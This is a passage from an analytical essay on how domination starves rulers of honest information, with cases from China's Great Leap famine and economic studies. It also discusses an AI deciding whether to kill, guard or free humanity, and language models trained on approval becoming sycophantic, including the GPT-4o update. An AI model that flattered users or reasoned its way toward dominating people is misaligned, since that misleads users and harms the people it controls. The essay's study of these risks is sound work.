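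The horse comparison assumes that AIs can do whatever people do with fewer resources. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* accepts that people would then have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because the resources that keep them alive would produce more if they went to AI. The reply was that perfect substitution is "a very big if", and that top chess players still have jobs although chess engines are cheaper and play much better. But chess players have jobs because human spectators like watching humans, and a superintelligence may not share that taste.

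The dominant agent's gain could be tiny compared with what it already has. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI building a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it collects by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and argues that Arnault would still say no. In the comments on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI could increase its resources by somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth by killing everyone. With so little to gain, he argued, even a very slight preference about humanity would decide whether the AI did so. Soares answered that his post concerned an AI with no such preference. He also thought that an AI that cared a little about something resembling humans might replace them with an improved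 copy.

Christiano's figures also support the case for free minds. If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, the information they provide doesn't have to be worth much. A one in a million chance that they would keep the AI from losing a thousandth of its resources to a mistake would be enough to offset what it gives up.

But an AI would give up much less by sparing people than by freeing them. Another commenter on Soares's post noted that an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human, because they would use few resources compared with the humans' own food and energy. People guarded this way would be alive but thoroughly dominated. The AI might have to remove the guards to get honest criticism, and it would then face the danger Soares describes, that humanity will build another superintelligence. If there were even a one in a million chance of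 losing everything this way, the expected loss would be a thousand times the benefit in the last paragraph.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends most on how much danger free people pose to the AI. An AI that could safely leave people free would gain more from their independence than it lost. The argument that an AI could bear the losses from domination is persuasive only if free people remain dangerous to it or if control brings large gains for some other reason. Christiano thinks an AI would be most likely to kill people while it was still fighting for power, either because it was competing with rival AIs or because it was too weak to be sure of overcoming humans otherwise. A few days' delay in such a fight could decide who gets most of the resources, and this is also when being misinformed would harm an agent most.

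People who control AI systems can argue that control keeps options open rather than closing them, because it lets them change their minds. Alexander points out that if Musk built an AI that obeyed him, he could order it to be maximally curious and then order it to stop if it started vivisecting people. If he built it to be curious from the start, he could never take the decision back. But he would still have to notice that something had gone wrong, and he may be relying on the AI to tell him.

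Human rulers' ability to withstand their mistakes explains only part of their ignorance. Katzenstein summarises Deutsch's idea of power as "the inability or unwillingness to learn". A ruler who is unwilling to learn may have judged that a lesson isn't worth the trouble, but one who is unable to learn has made no such judgement, and if he can withstand his mistakes it is only by luck.

### Displacement

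*Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* describes dominance as, among other things, "the power to arrange who pays". In the essay, this is why the leading mind carries on towards a collapse it can foresee.

Shifting losses onto others differs from being able to absorb them, because it lets a ruler benefit even when the total losses exceed his gains. Suppose control brings him 10 and causes losses of 30. If he bears a fifth of the losses, he loses 6 and is still ahead by 4. He would have a reason to stop only if his share rose above a third. Restraining him therefore requires making him bear more of the losses, not just showing that domination is wasteful.

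According to the essay, a leader will hold back only when it can no longer escape the consequences, and everyone else can be expected to accept a rule limiting whoever is on top, because any of them might rise and none knows who will. That seems reasonable for a society of equals, but it is less reassuring for people facing a superintelligence, since they already know who is on top.

Rules of this kind also have gaps. If a law caps how much computing power one AI may hold, the leader can seek an advantage through better data, more efficient algorithms, or influence over whoever writes the law. It can also allow real freedom on every question it doesn't care about and control only the few that it does. Such selective control is a problem for the argument that domination defeats itself. A ruler who lets people speak freely about crops, medicine and engineering, and punishes them only for discussing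 the succession, might get most of the benefits of honest advice. He would still be dangerously ignorant of plots against him, but he would know much more about everything else.

A dominant agent can displace losses only onto others who can absorb them and can't retaliate, and some losses are hard to displace onto anyone. A ruler who wrongly believes that his guards are loyal may be overthrown, and he can't transfer that loss to his subjects. An AI with a mistaken theory of physics will build machines that don't work, regardless of whom it rules. An agent also can't displace losses onto people it has killed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a single decision-maker at the highest level with no rival able to challenge it. A singleton that had killed everyone else and owned everything would bear every later loss itself. It could only postpone those losses, which would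 help only if it didn't care much about the distant future.

### The points in dispute

The two sides disagree about five things:

- **How far subordinates distort their reports.** If people under someone's power still tell him most of what he needs to know, he has little to replace or afford.
- **Whether substitutes work.** Designed minds, scans and simulations have to catch the mistakes that free people would have caught, including mistakes their maker also built into them.
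- **Whether the dominant agent wants correction.** It may welcome news that its facts are wrong and still fight anyone who tries to change its goals.
- **What lost options are worth.** Free minds may produce things that nobody can plan for, but some of those things could threaten the agent that left them free.
- **Who bears the loss.** A large cost won't restrain a dominant agent if others pay most of it, while a small one may be enough to end its rule if it affects the loyalty of its guards.

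## How much subordination distorts what people report

A ruler who hears only praise loses information, but we can't tell how much from stories like Colonel Lloyd's. If his subordinates distort their reports a little, or always in the same way, he can allow for it and still rule with fairly good information. If they distort their reports heavily and unpredictably, he may be better off ignoring them.

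### What a dishonest report is worth

Suppose a ruler has tried a new farming programme in one district and must decide whether to extend it to the whole country. Before he hears anything, he thinks it equally likely that the programme works or fails. His subordinates always report success if it works. If it fails, they still report success with probability *q*, and otherwise they admit the failure. When the ruler hears that the programme succeeded, the probability that it really did is

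1 / (1 + *q*)

If subordinates report a failure as a success with a probability *q* of 0.1, a success report raises the ruler's belief that the programme worked from 0.5 to 0.91. If *q* is 0.9, the same report raises it only to 0.53. Reports of failure are always true, because nobody in this example has a reason to invent one, but they become rarer as *q* rises. The programme fails in 50 percent of cases, but when *q* is 0.9 the ruler hears of a failure in only 5 percent of cases.

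Now suppose that a programme that works is worth 10 to him, one that fails is worth nothing, and keeping the old methods is worth 6. His average result depends on whether he allows for the lying:

| *q* | Belief after a success report | Average if he allows for lying | Average if he believes every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
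| 0.9 | 0.53 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Without any reports, the ruler would keep the old methods and get 6. If he knows how often his subordinates lie, their reports can't leave him worse off than that, because he can ignore them. If he believes them while they hide nine failures in ten, he averages 5.3, less than he would get with no reports. The largest losses therefore occur only when subordinates lie and the ruler misjudges how much they are lying.

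A ruler can recover the truth from exaggerated reports if he knows how much they exaggerate. If every district adds exactly half to its harvest, he can divide by 1.5 to get the true figure. He can't do this if the exaggeration varies between districts in ways he can't see. And if his subordinates say the same thing whatever happens, their reports contain no information. The mathematician David Blackwell worked out the general principle in the early 1950s. Economists call one report a garbling of another if it could be produced by scrambling the other, without knowing anything more about the truth. No decision-maker can do better with the garbling than with the original, whatever his goals.

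### Why a hundred reports may be worth two

A ruler with a large bureaucracy might hope that his officials' errors cancel out. They do if the errors are unrelated. If *n* reports are equally noisy and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred reports are worth about nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two, and adding more hardly helps, because even a million are worth no more than two. Averaging removes the errors that are peculiar to each official and leaves the part they share.

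Officials who fear the same leader have a reason to err in the same direction. If he knows the size of their shared error, he can correct for it. The damage comes from shared errors he can't predict, such as those that depend on how badly his last purge frightened everyone. If the correlation between officials' errors is 0.5, he learns about as much from a hundred officials as from two equally accurate outsiders who don't care what he thinks.

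People also share errors for reasons unrelated to power. Free advisers may have gone to the same schools or may use the same faulty method of estimating a crop from the roadside. The harm to a ruler from domination is only the extra correlation it creates among advisers' errors, and none of the studies discussed below measures that directly.

### Why people tell superiors what they want to hear

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold because of the expected consequences. His *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) applies the term to opinions about governments, religions and social customs. People who falsify their preferences mislead one another as well as the ruler, because each discontented person sees others who appear content.

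In *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran shows how this distortion can hide a revolt until it happens. Imagine ten people, each of whom will join the opposition once a certain percentage of the population has joined. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person protests, which makes 10 percent, and nobody follows. Now suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a bad week, and his threshold drops to 10. He joins, which makes 20 percent and brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Private feeling has barely changed, so even a ruler who knew the average level of discontent could have missed the danger.

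Preference falsification also happens without a ruler. People hide their opinions from neighbours and colleagues whose only power over them is disapproval, so some of the silence under a dictator would exist in a free country too.

The same is true of the flattery in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast. A supervisor asks a worker to investigate something but has no objective way to judge his answer. She can only compare it with her own impression, so she rewards him when the two agree. If he has some idea of what she thinks, he gains by moving his answer towards it. Say his own work points to a harvest of 60 and he guesses that she expects 100. He might report 80. She could work back to 60 if she knew exactly what he took her view to be and how far he had moved towards it, but she usually won't, so some of what he learned is lost. (AI systems trained on people's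 approval have a similar incentive.)

In Prendergast's model, the worker is an ordinary employee who flatters his supervisor because a bonus is at stake, not because he is afraid. The supervisor can reduce the flattery by making his pay depend less on her judgement, but he may then work less hard. She also knows that he flatters her. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, point out that because she allows for this, the lost information doesn't bias her decisions in any particular direction. Like the ruler in the third column of the table, she has less information to act on.

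Lies may also be hard to take back. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models a dictator who corrects his policies using only what his advisers tell him. Suppose steel output is 20 percent below plan and an adviser has admitted to only 5 percent. If the adviser tells the truth, output will appear to collapse in a month when nothing happened. He can't explain the drop by admitting that he lied, so he looks incompetent. Putkaradze therefore assumes that deception never decreases. In the model, the dictator keeps good control for a few months to a year. The country then deteriorates over many years, while he still thinks his government is doing a reasonable job.

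This result depends largely on the assumption, because the system becomes more stable when Putkaradze lets advisers quietly reduce their deception while things are close to plan. The model also matches Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940, but collectivisation and bad weather could produce similar figures without any deception by advisers. The model is most useful for explaining why an official who has exaggerated once might have to keep exaggerating.

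### China's Great Leap famine

The best-studied case of false reporting to a ruler is the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao Zedong began in 1958 to industrialise China rapidly. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million, mostly in the countryside. Mao's government had closed the private grain markets, so no rise in prices could reveal a shortage. It also controlled the newspapers, which were full of reports of agricultural miracles. The leaders in Beijing therefore depended almost entirely on provincial officials for information about the harvest.

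The officials competed to announce record yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. Fan and colleagues recount that a commune in Henan claimed 2,015 jin of wheat per mu on 8 June 1958. (A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare.) By late September the record was 8,585. Rice claims rose from 3,275 jin per mu in July to 60,437 by September, or about 450 tonnes per hectare, dozens of times what a good modern field produces.

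All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated their 1958 grain output. Jilin exaggerated least, adding 13.4 percent, while Sichuan doubled its figure and Shandong added 307.8 percent. If Jilin and Shandong had each reported 200 units of grain, Jilin would have had about 176 and Shandong about 49. A leader who knew that every province exaggerated, but not which exaggerated most, could not have told from those reports which of the two had more grain.

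China's leaders did try to allow for this. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao an estimate that explicitly corrected for exaggeration. He put the harvest at 425 million tons and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put it at about 200 million, so Tan had discounted the reports far too little.

The false figures also led officials to take grain that villagers needed to eat. According to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), the central government told officials to collect 80 to 90 percent of the grain a place produced beyond its own needs. Suppose a village grew 100 tons, needed 80 to eat, and had reported 200. Its surplus would appear to be 120 tons, and 85 percent of that is 102 tons, more than the entire crop. Rather than admit they had exaggerated, many officials accused farmers of hiding grain, ransacked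 their homes and denied them rations. Between 1957 and 1959 the amount of grain the state took rose by 40 percent while output fell by 13 percent.

### Who knew about the famine

Accurate figures existed at lower levels. Xue Muqiao, who then ran the National Bureau of Statistics, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders but keep the real numbers in case the central government asked for them later.

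Fan and colleagues tried to measure this gap between what the provinces knew and what Beijing knew. They couldn't observe what officials believed, so they looked at what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. An official who knew about a famine would presumably send grain towards it. Beijing decided how much grain to move between provinces. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain they collected to sell back to hungry villages, and could do so without telling Beijing.

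The data cover 1954 to 1966 and measure the famine's severity in four ways, including excess deaths and the size of the generation born during it. Provincial officials were sending more grain back to villages in the worst-hit provinces by 1959, if not earlier. Beijing didn't adjust its grain transfers to the famine until 1961. In 1959 it took more grain out of the provinces whose harvests had fallen furthest, and it exported 4.16 million tons, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that 14.2 million people died in 1959 and 1960. After Beijing started organising relief, deaths fell from 10.12 million in 1960 to 2.12 million in 1961.

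The same kind of test can show that people were sincerely mistaken. Fan and colleagues cite Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), who studied Wall Street employees dealing in securitised mortgages. Near the peak of the American housing bubble, most of these employees were buying homes for themselves, not selling. They seem to have believed what they told their superiors, whereas the provincial officials knew people were starving and concealed it.

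The inference about Beijing is weaker than the one about the provinces because it assumes that Mao would have sent relief if he had known about the famine. Fan and colleagues argue that letting peasants starve would have been politically suicidal for a party that depended on their support, and that Mao eventually reversed his policies. But in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, Zhou (2016) concludes from Chinese state archives that the failure of the Great Leap was quickly evident and purposefully ignored. If Mao knew about the famine but cared more about steel, he would also have left his grain transfers unchanged.

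Some bad news did reach the top. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the Great Leap and the false production figures at a leadership meeting in Lushan. Mao purged him, and local officials learned that it was dangerous to report bad news. A few of them had also reported grain shortages that year. The central government asked them to solve the problem themselves, and several months later they replied that it was under control, although the shortages had got worse. Deception therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Mao had enough information to start asking questions, but he punished the most senior person who gave it to him and accepted reassurance from the rest.

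### Weak administration

A government can cause a famine without believing any false reports. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) report that even after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they estimate people needed to stay alive. The food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed. Across 19 provinces, they found that death rates during the famine were higher where farming was more productive, which was not true in other years.

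They don't trust the production figures from the time either, and estimate harvests mainly from things like weather, soil, land area and rural population.

Their explanation is that the government fixed each region's grain quota in advance, from harvest figures that were often two years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. Region A usually grows 250 tons and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests are a fifth smaller. To give everyone the same amount on average, the government takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year. In a good year A keeps 144 tons and B keeps 141. In a bad year A grows 200 tons and keeps 94, while B grows 136 and keeps 107. People in the more fertile region starve, although the country has grown 336 tons and needs only 300.

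Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. Nobody in their example lies. The quotas were inflexible partly because China was huge and poor, with bad roads and few rural telephones, and partly because about seven people in Beijing made almost all decisions about grain.

But they think the government may also have had a good reason for ignoring local reports. Officials who wanted to keep grain for their villages or for themselves understated the harvest, and officials who wanted promotion overstated it. If the quota doesn't depend on what an official says, he has no reason to lie about the harvest, but a true report that it failed also has no effect. Some of the damage caused by distorted information may therefore look like rigid administration, since a ruler who trusts no one has to use rules that ignore what people know.

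Fan and colleagues object that the system was not always so rigid. From 1954 to 1962, except in 1959 and 1960, the state usually took less grain from provinces whose harvests fell. When floods hit Hubei in 1954, the state reduced what it took there from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent in 450,000 tons from elsewhere. They conclude that the central government could respond when it knew about a disaster.

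The evidence in Meng and colleagues is consistent with both explanations. For every kilogram by which the harvest fell short of the government's projection, the countryside kept about 0.5 kilograms less in ordinary years and about 0.7 kilograms less during the famine. The quotas were never fully flexible, and they became less so when officials were most afraid to tell the truth. Nobody can work out from these figures what share of the deaths was due to lying. The range of 32 to 43 percent measures the effect of quotas that didn't adjust, whatever the reason. It also combines the harm from taking too much grain with the harm from sending relief too late, which Meng and colleagues say they can't separate.

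### Fear, ambition, belief and selection

Officials who clearly exaggerated may have done so out of fear, but they might also have hoped for promotion or sincerely believed in the Great Leap. Or Mao might have replaced honest officials with enthusiasts, so that the reports changed even though no individual changed what he said. A ruler could make frightened officials more candid by protecting them, but that wouldn't help if they were fanatics or had poor judgment.

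He and Wu try to isolate the effect of fear. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom". When he got far more than he expected, he turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, in which the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" and sent many to labour camps. This is an especially clear example of a dominant agent withdrawing a promise not to punish candour.

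He and Wu compare about 1,400 counties. In those where the purge had more victims, officials were more likely to inflate their harvest reports during the Great Leap, and they inflated them by more. They also took more grain from farmers, and more people died. He and Wu found no evidence that the purge had increased the turnover of county party secretaries or changed where they came from, which counts against the idea that it had these effects by replacing honest officials with zealots.

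Counties with more purge victims might have differed from others to begin with. To deal with this, He and Wu use the timing of the civil war. Counties that the Communists happened to occupy later had noticeably more purge victims and more famine deaths. This helps, but late occupation may have affected famine deaths in other ways. Meng and colleagues cite earlier studies that found politically zealous leaders were more likely in provinces that came under Communist control late. If the same was true of counties, some of the effect that He and Wu attribute to fear could be due to ideology.

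The best-known evidence for the role of ambition is in doubt. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who were one rank lower and had more to gain from promotion. The alternates took more grain, and Kung and Chen calculated that political rank alone explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate. But the American Political Science Review, which published the article, said in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable.

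*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared officials who ranked just above and just below the line for full membership, and again found that rank affected how much grain they took, so the general idea is more credible than the original number. The finding also matters for the argument about domination, because a ruler who stopped punishing people would still hear exaggerations from those who wanted his favour.

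Sincere belief seems a poor explanation for what provincial officials reported in 1959, because they were already sending grain back to the villages. It may explain Mao better. Fan and colleagues think he knew the reports were inflated but underestimated by how much, because he wanted the campaign to succeed. His case corresponds to the last column of the farming programme's table.

The selection of subordinates probably matters more in regimes that have lasted longer. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, survey research on dictatorships and write that dictators end up, "almost as a rule", in an informational vacuum, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. This is their judgement of a large literature, not a measurement. If they are right, domination still deprives the ruler of information, but partly because he appoints people who don't have it.

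Peasants suffered nearly all of the harm from one of the worst failures of information in history. It weakened Mao for a while but didn't end his dominance. He faced unusual criticism at a party meeting in 1962 and lost influence to Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader. Four years later he launched the Cultural Revolution to remove Liu.

### Growth figures and night lights

We can't judge from a single catastrophe how much distortion is normal. The economist Luis Martínez looked for distortion in data from 184 countries for 1992 to 2013. He compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of artificial light at night, which tends to increase with economic activity and which governments can't easily fake. He measured political freedom with an index from Freedom House.

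Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, found that the same increase in night-time light accompanied a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, a country that grows by 2 percent reports 2.7. This overstatement is much smaller than the claims made in 1958, but after twenty years the official economy would be about 15 percent larger than the real one.

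Autocracies might also produce a different amount of light from democracies for the same economic activity, perhaps because they have more mining or fewer cities, or they might have less competent statisticians. In a draft first circulated in 2017, Martinez found that economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification couldn't explain the pattern. The overstatement was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for certain foreign aid. Differences in lighting don't easily explain that timing.

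But satellite data can't show who is deceiving whom. If local officials inflate their figures to please the ruler, he loses information. If the ruler knows the true figures and publishes false ones to impress voters and foreign lenders, only the public is misinformed. The timing around elections and aid suggests that quite a lot of the exaggeration is meant for voters and lenders. Martínez's result is therefore fairly weak evidence that leaders of unchecked governments believe the figures they publish, though it is strong evidence that those figures are less accurate.

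### Masters who needed to know

Slaveholders' behaviour gives some idea of how much they valued honest information and careful work. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued that pain is an effective way to make people work hard but a poor way to make them work carefully. An overseer can see whether a gang in a mine or a cane field is slowing down, but he can't easily tell whether a craftsman is doing his best or an agent is getting a good price. A man with a grievance has many ways to do such work badly without being caught. Fenoaltea therefore expected masters to use the whip for work that depends on effort, and rewards, including the prospect of freedom, for work that depends on care.

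Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci similarly argued in *Slavery and Information* (2013) that threats are less useful the more a slave knows about his work that his master doesn't, because the master can't tell whether to carry them out. He compared this prediction with evidence from ancient Rome and the Atlantic world, and found that in both places slaves whose jobs gave them more private knowledge had a better chance of being freed.

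A lack of information restrained some masters, at least towards some of their slaves, but it didn't lead them to give up slavery. They offered rewards where they needed a slave's knowledge and otherwise kept using the whip, which suggests that they could manage the problem and remain dominant. The promise of freedom also gave a slave a reason to work well but no way to enforce the promise.

The historical pattern has other possible causes. Skilled slaves in towns had more opportunities to earn money and buy their freedom, and masters who lived or worked closely with certain slaves may have become attached to them. Not every master behaved as the theory predicts, either. Lloyd whipped his grooms, even though looking after expensive horses depends on care.

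### Power in teams

Experiments can rule out many of the alternative explanations that remain open in historical studies, but only by using much weaker forms of power. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (Kelly See and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In one, working professionals rated their own power and their co-workers rated how well they took advice. In two others, the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others before they all made estimates and received advice. People with more power gave advice less weight, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the last study, their final answers were also less accurate.

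The powerful participants in these experiments didn't use the advice available to them, even though nobody had to flatter anyone. If rulers behave like this, honest subordinates would solve only part of the problem, and Mao's treatment of Peng would look like an extreme version of ordinary behavior.

In the three studies of *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick, 2013), leaders who felt more powerful talked more, and their teams communicated less and performed worse. This happened only when the leader held a formal position, presumably because people put up with being talked over by someone who is officially in charge. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so an independent replication would be particularly valuable.

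A participant who feels powerful for an hour in a laboratory does not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, because the others can go home and the leader can't harm them. These studies leave out the fear that seems to have mattered most in China. They are also too short to show whether a leader would learn from bad results to listen more.

*Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams* (Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky, 2015) analysed 5,104 Himalayan expeditions with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died. Neither difference appeared among people climbing alone, which suggests that the cause is how teams work together rather than something like a national taste for risk. In a separate experiment, expert climbers expected a hierarchical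 team to coordinate better but share less information.

The researchers measured the values of the climbers' countries, not how much power each leader had or what anyone failed to tell him, so they can't show that silence caused the deaths. But we would expect this pattern if obedience helps a team carry out a plan and makes its members slower to say when it is going wrong. Given these results, a leader who cared only about reaching the summit might choose hierarchy.

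## What is lost when AI systems are trained to please

A company that trains an AI system has more control over the system's answers than a ruler has over his officials' reports. Mao could punish officials who sent him bad news, but they still decided what to write. A developer can change the system until it stops producing unwelcome answers, and may do so without meaning to.

Researchers call the usual result sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, a preference or someone's view of themselves when the situation calls for correction or doubt. Agreement alone isn't a fault, because a user who is right should be told so.

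### How approval becomes agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then usually train it on people's judgements, by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices and give any answer a score.
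3. The developer adjusts the first model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

An AI system can learn to flatter users without anyone asking for it. If people sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and the last step of training makes agreement more common.

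*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates the size of this effect in an idealised case. In that case, training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*βr*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30 percent of the time before this training, and people comparing an endorsement with a correction choose the endorsement 60 percent of the time. If all endorsements score alike and all corrections score alike, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5^*β*. The model then endorses the belief 39 percent of the time with *β* at 1, 76 percent with *β* at 5, and 96 percent with *β* at 10. If people had instead chosen the correction 60 percent of the time, training with *β* at 10 would have cut endorsement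 to below 1 percent. Training can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into a response the model almost always gives, whether that majority prefers the endorsement or the correction.

Shapira and colleagues then took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring answer, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Selecting for approval therefore favoured accuracy on most questions, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether his question is one of them.

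They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person asking the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception. The rater is then in the same position as the supervisor in Prendergast's theory of yes-men.

### Early tests and the GPT-4o update

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Even a tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27 percent.

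Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy by analysing 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Agreement with the user's views was one of the better predictors of which answer people chose, but people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the odds much. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so training on people's approval can't be the whole explanation.

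Those assistants are long out of date, but a much larger case followed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

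Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it had realised something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

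OpenAI had an independent signal from its testers but gave it less weight than the popularity figures. Its control over the model then helped it recover, because it could restore the earlier version in about 24 hours. A ruler can't do the same with officials who have learned to flatter him, and the advisers in Putkaradze's model can never take back a lie.

### How common it is, and what it does to users

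More recent measurements vary a lot, partly because researchers count different things. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 percent of medical and mathematical cases. But they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent of cases, a figure that matters more to someone who wants the truth.

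Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and gave them to 14 models, some from early 2026. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent. Adding a short profile that matched the user raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The AI model that graded the responses agreed with human judges about 92 percent of the time, so very small differences between models may mean little.

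They also found that people's preference for agreement is weaker than the usual account of sycophancy suggests. In the comparisons Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, with ties making up the rest. In a newer collection, with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right. These findings are only partly reassuring, because strong training can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. The loss of accuracy also depends a good deal on whose ratings the developer uses. When users made false moral claims, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23 points, while the raters in the newer collection leaned slightly against it.

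Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In the 2025 preprint, the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, which may help explain the effect. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

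Flattery can also make people overconfident about facts. Suppose a user is 60 percent sure of a claim and an assistant confirms it three times. If he treats each answer as independent and 80 percent reliable, he should become 99 percent sure. But if the assistant would have agreed with him whether or not he was right, he should still be 60 percent sure. *SWAY* (2026) summarises research in which sycophantic models increased users' confidence without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

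Most of this loss falls on users rather than on the company that controls the model. Users make worse decisions, but they like the product and come back to it. This is a clear case of a dominant agent shifting harm onto others. A developer bears more of the loss when it relies on its own models for advice, or when the flattery is embarrassing enough to make the news.

### Flattery without fear

An official who reports a record harvest during a famine knows what he is hiding, but a flattering model may have no hidden opinion, because training doesn't require one. Breeders who keep the tamest animals in each generation get animals that are actually tame. Developers who keep reinforcing pleasing answers can similarly get a model that flatters without fearing them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a learned substitute for the intended goal, and argues that better instructions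 won't fix it because what training rewards has to change.

Some flattery hides knowledge in a limited sense. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to analyse famous poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet. The assistants could name the real author of every poem when asked directly, yet they frequently repeated the user's mistake. A user could have got the right name by asking a neutral question, just as Colonel Lloyd got an honest answer from a man who took him for a stranger. But on a question of taste or judgement, a model might have no opinion of its own to uncover, even if it praises an essay to one user and criticises it to another.

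Protecting critics from punishment can help a ruler whose subordinates are afraid, but not a user whose assistant isn't afraid. Concealing what one hopes to hear can help both. In Kuran's account, people who falsify their preferences stay discontented, so a small change can set off a revolt. An assistant that flatters because training selected for it needn't be hiding any discontent, so the dictator's dilemma applies to AI more readily as a problem of information than as a problem of security.

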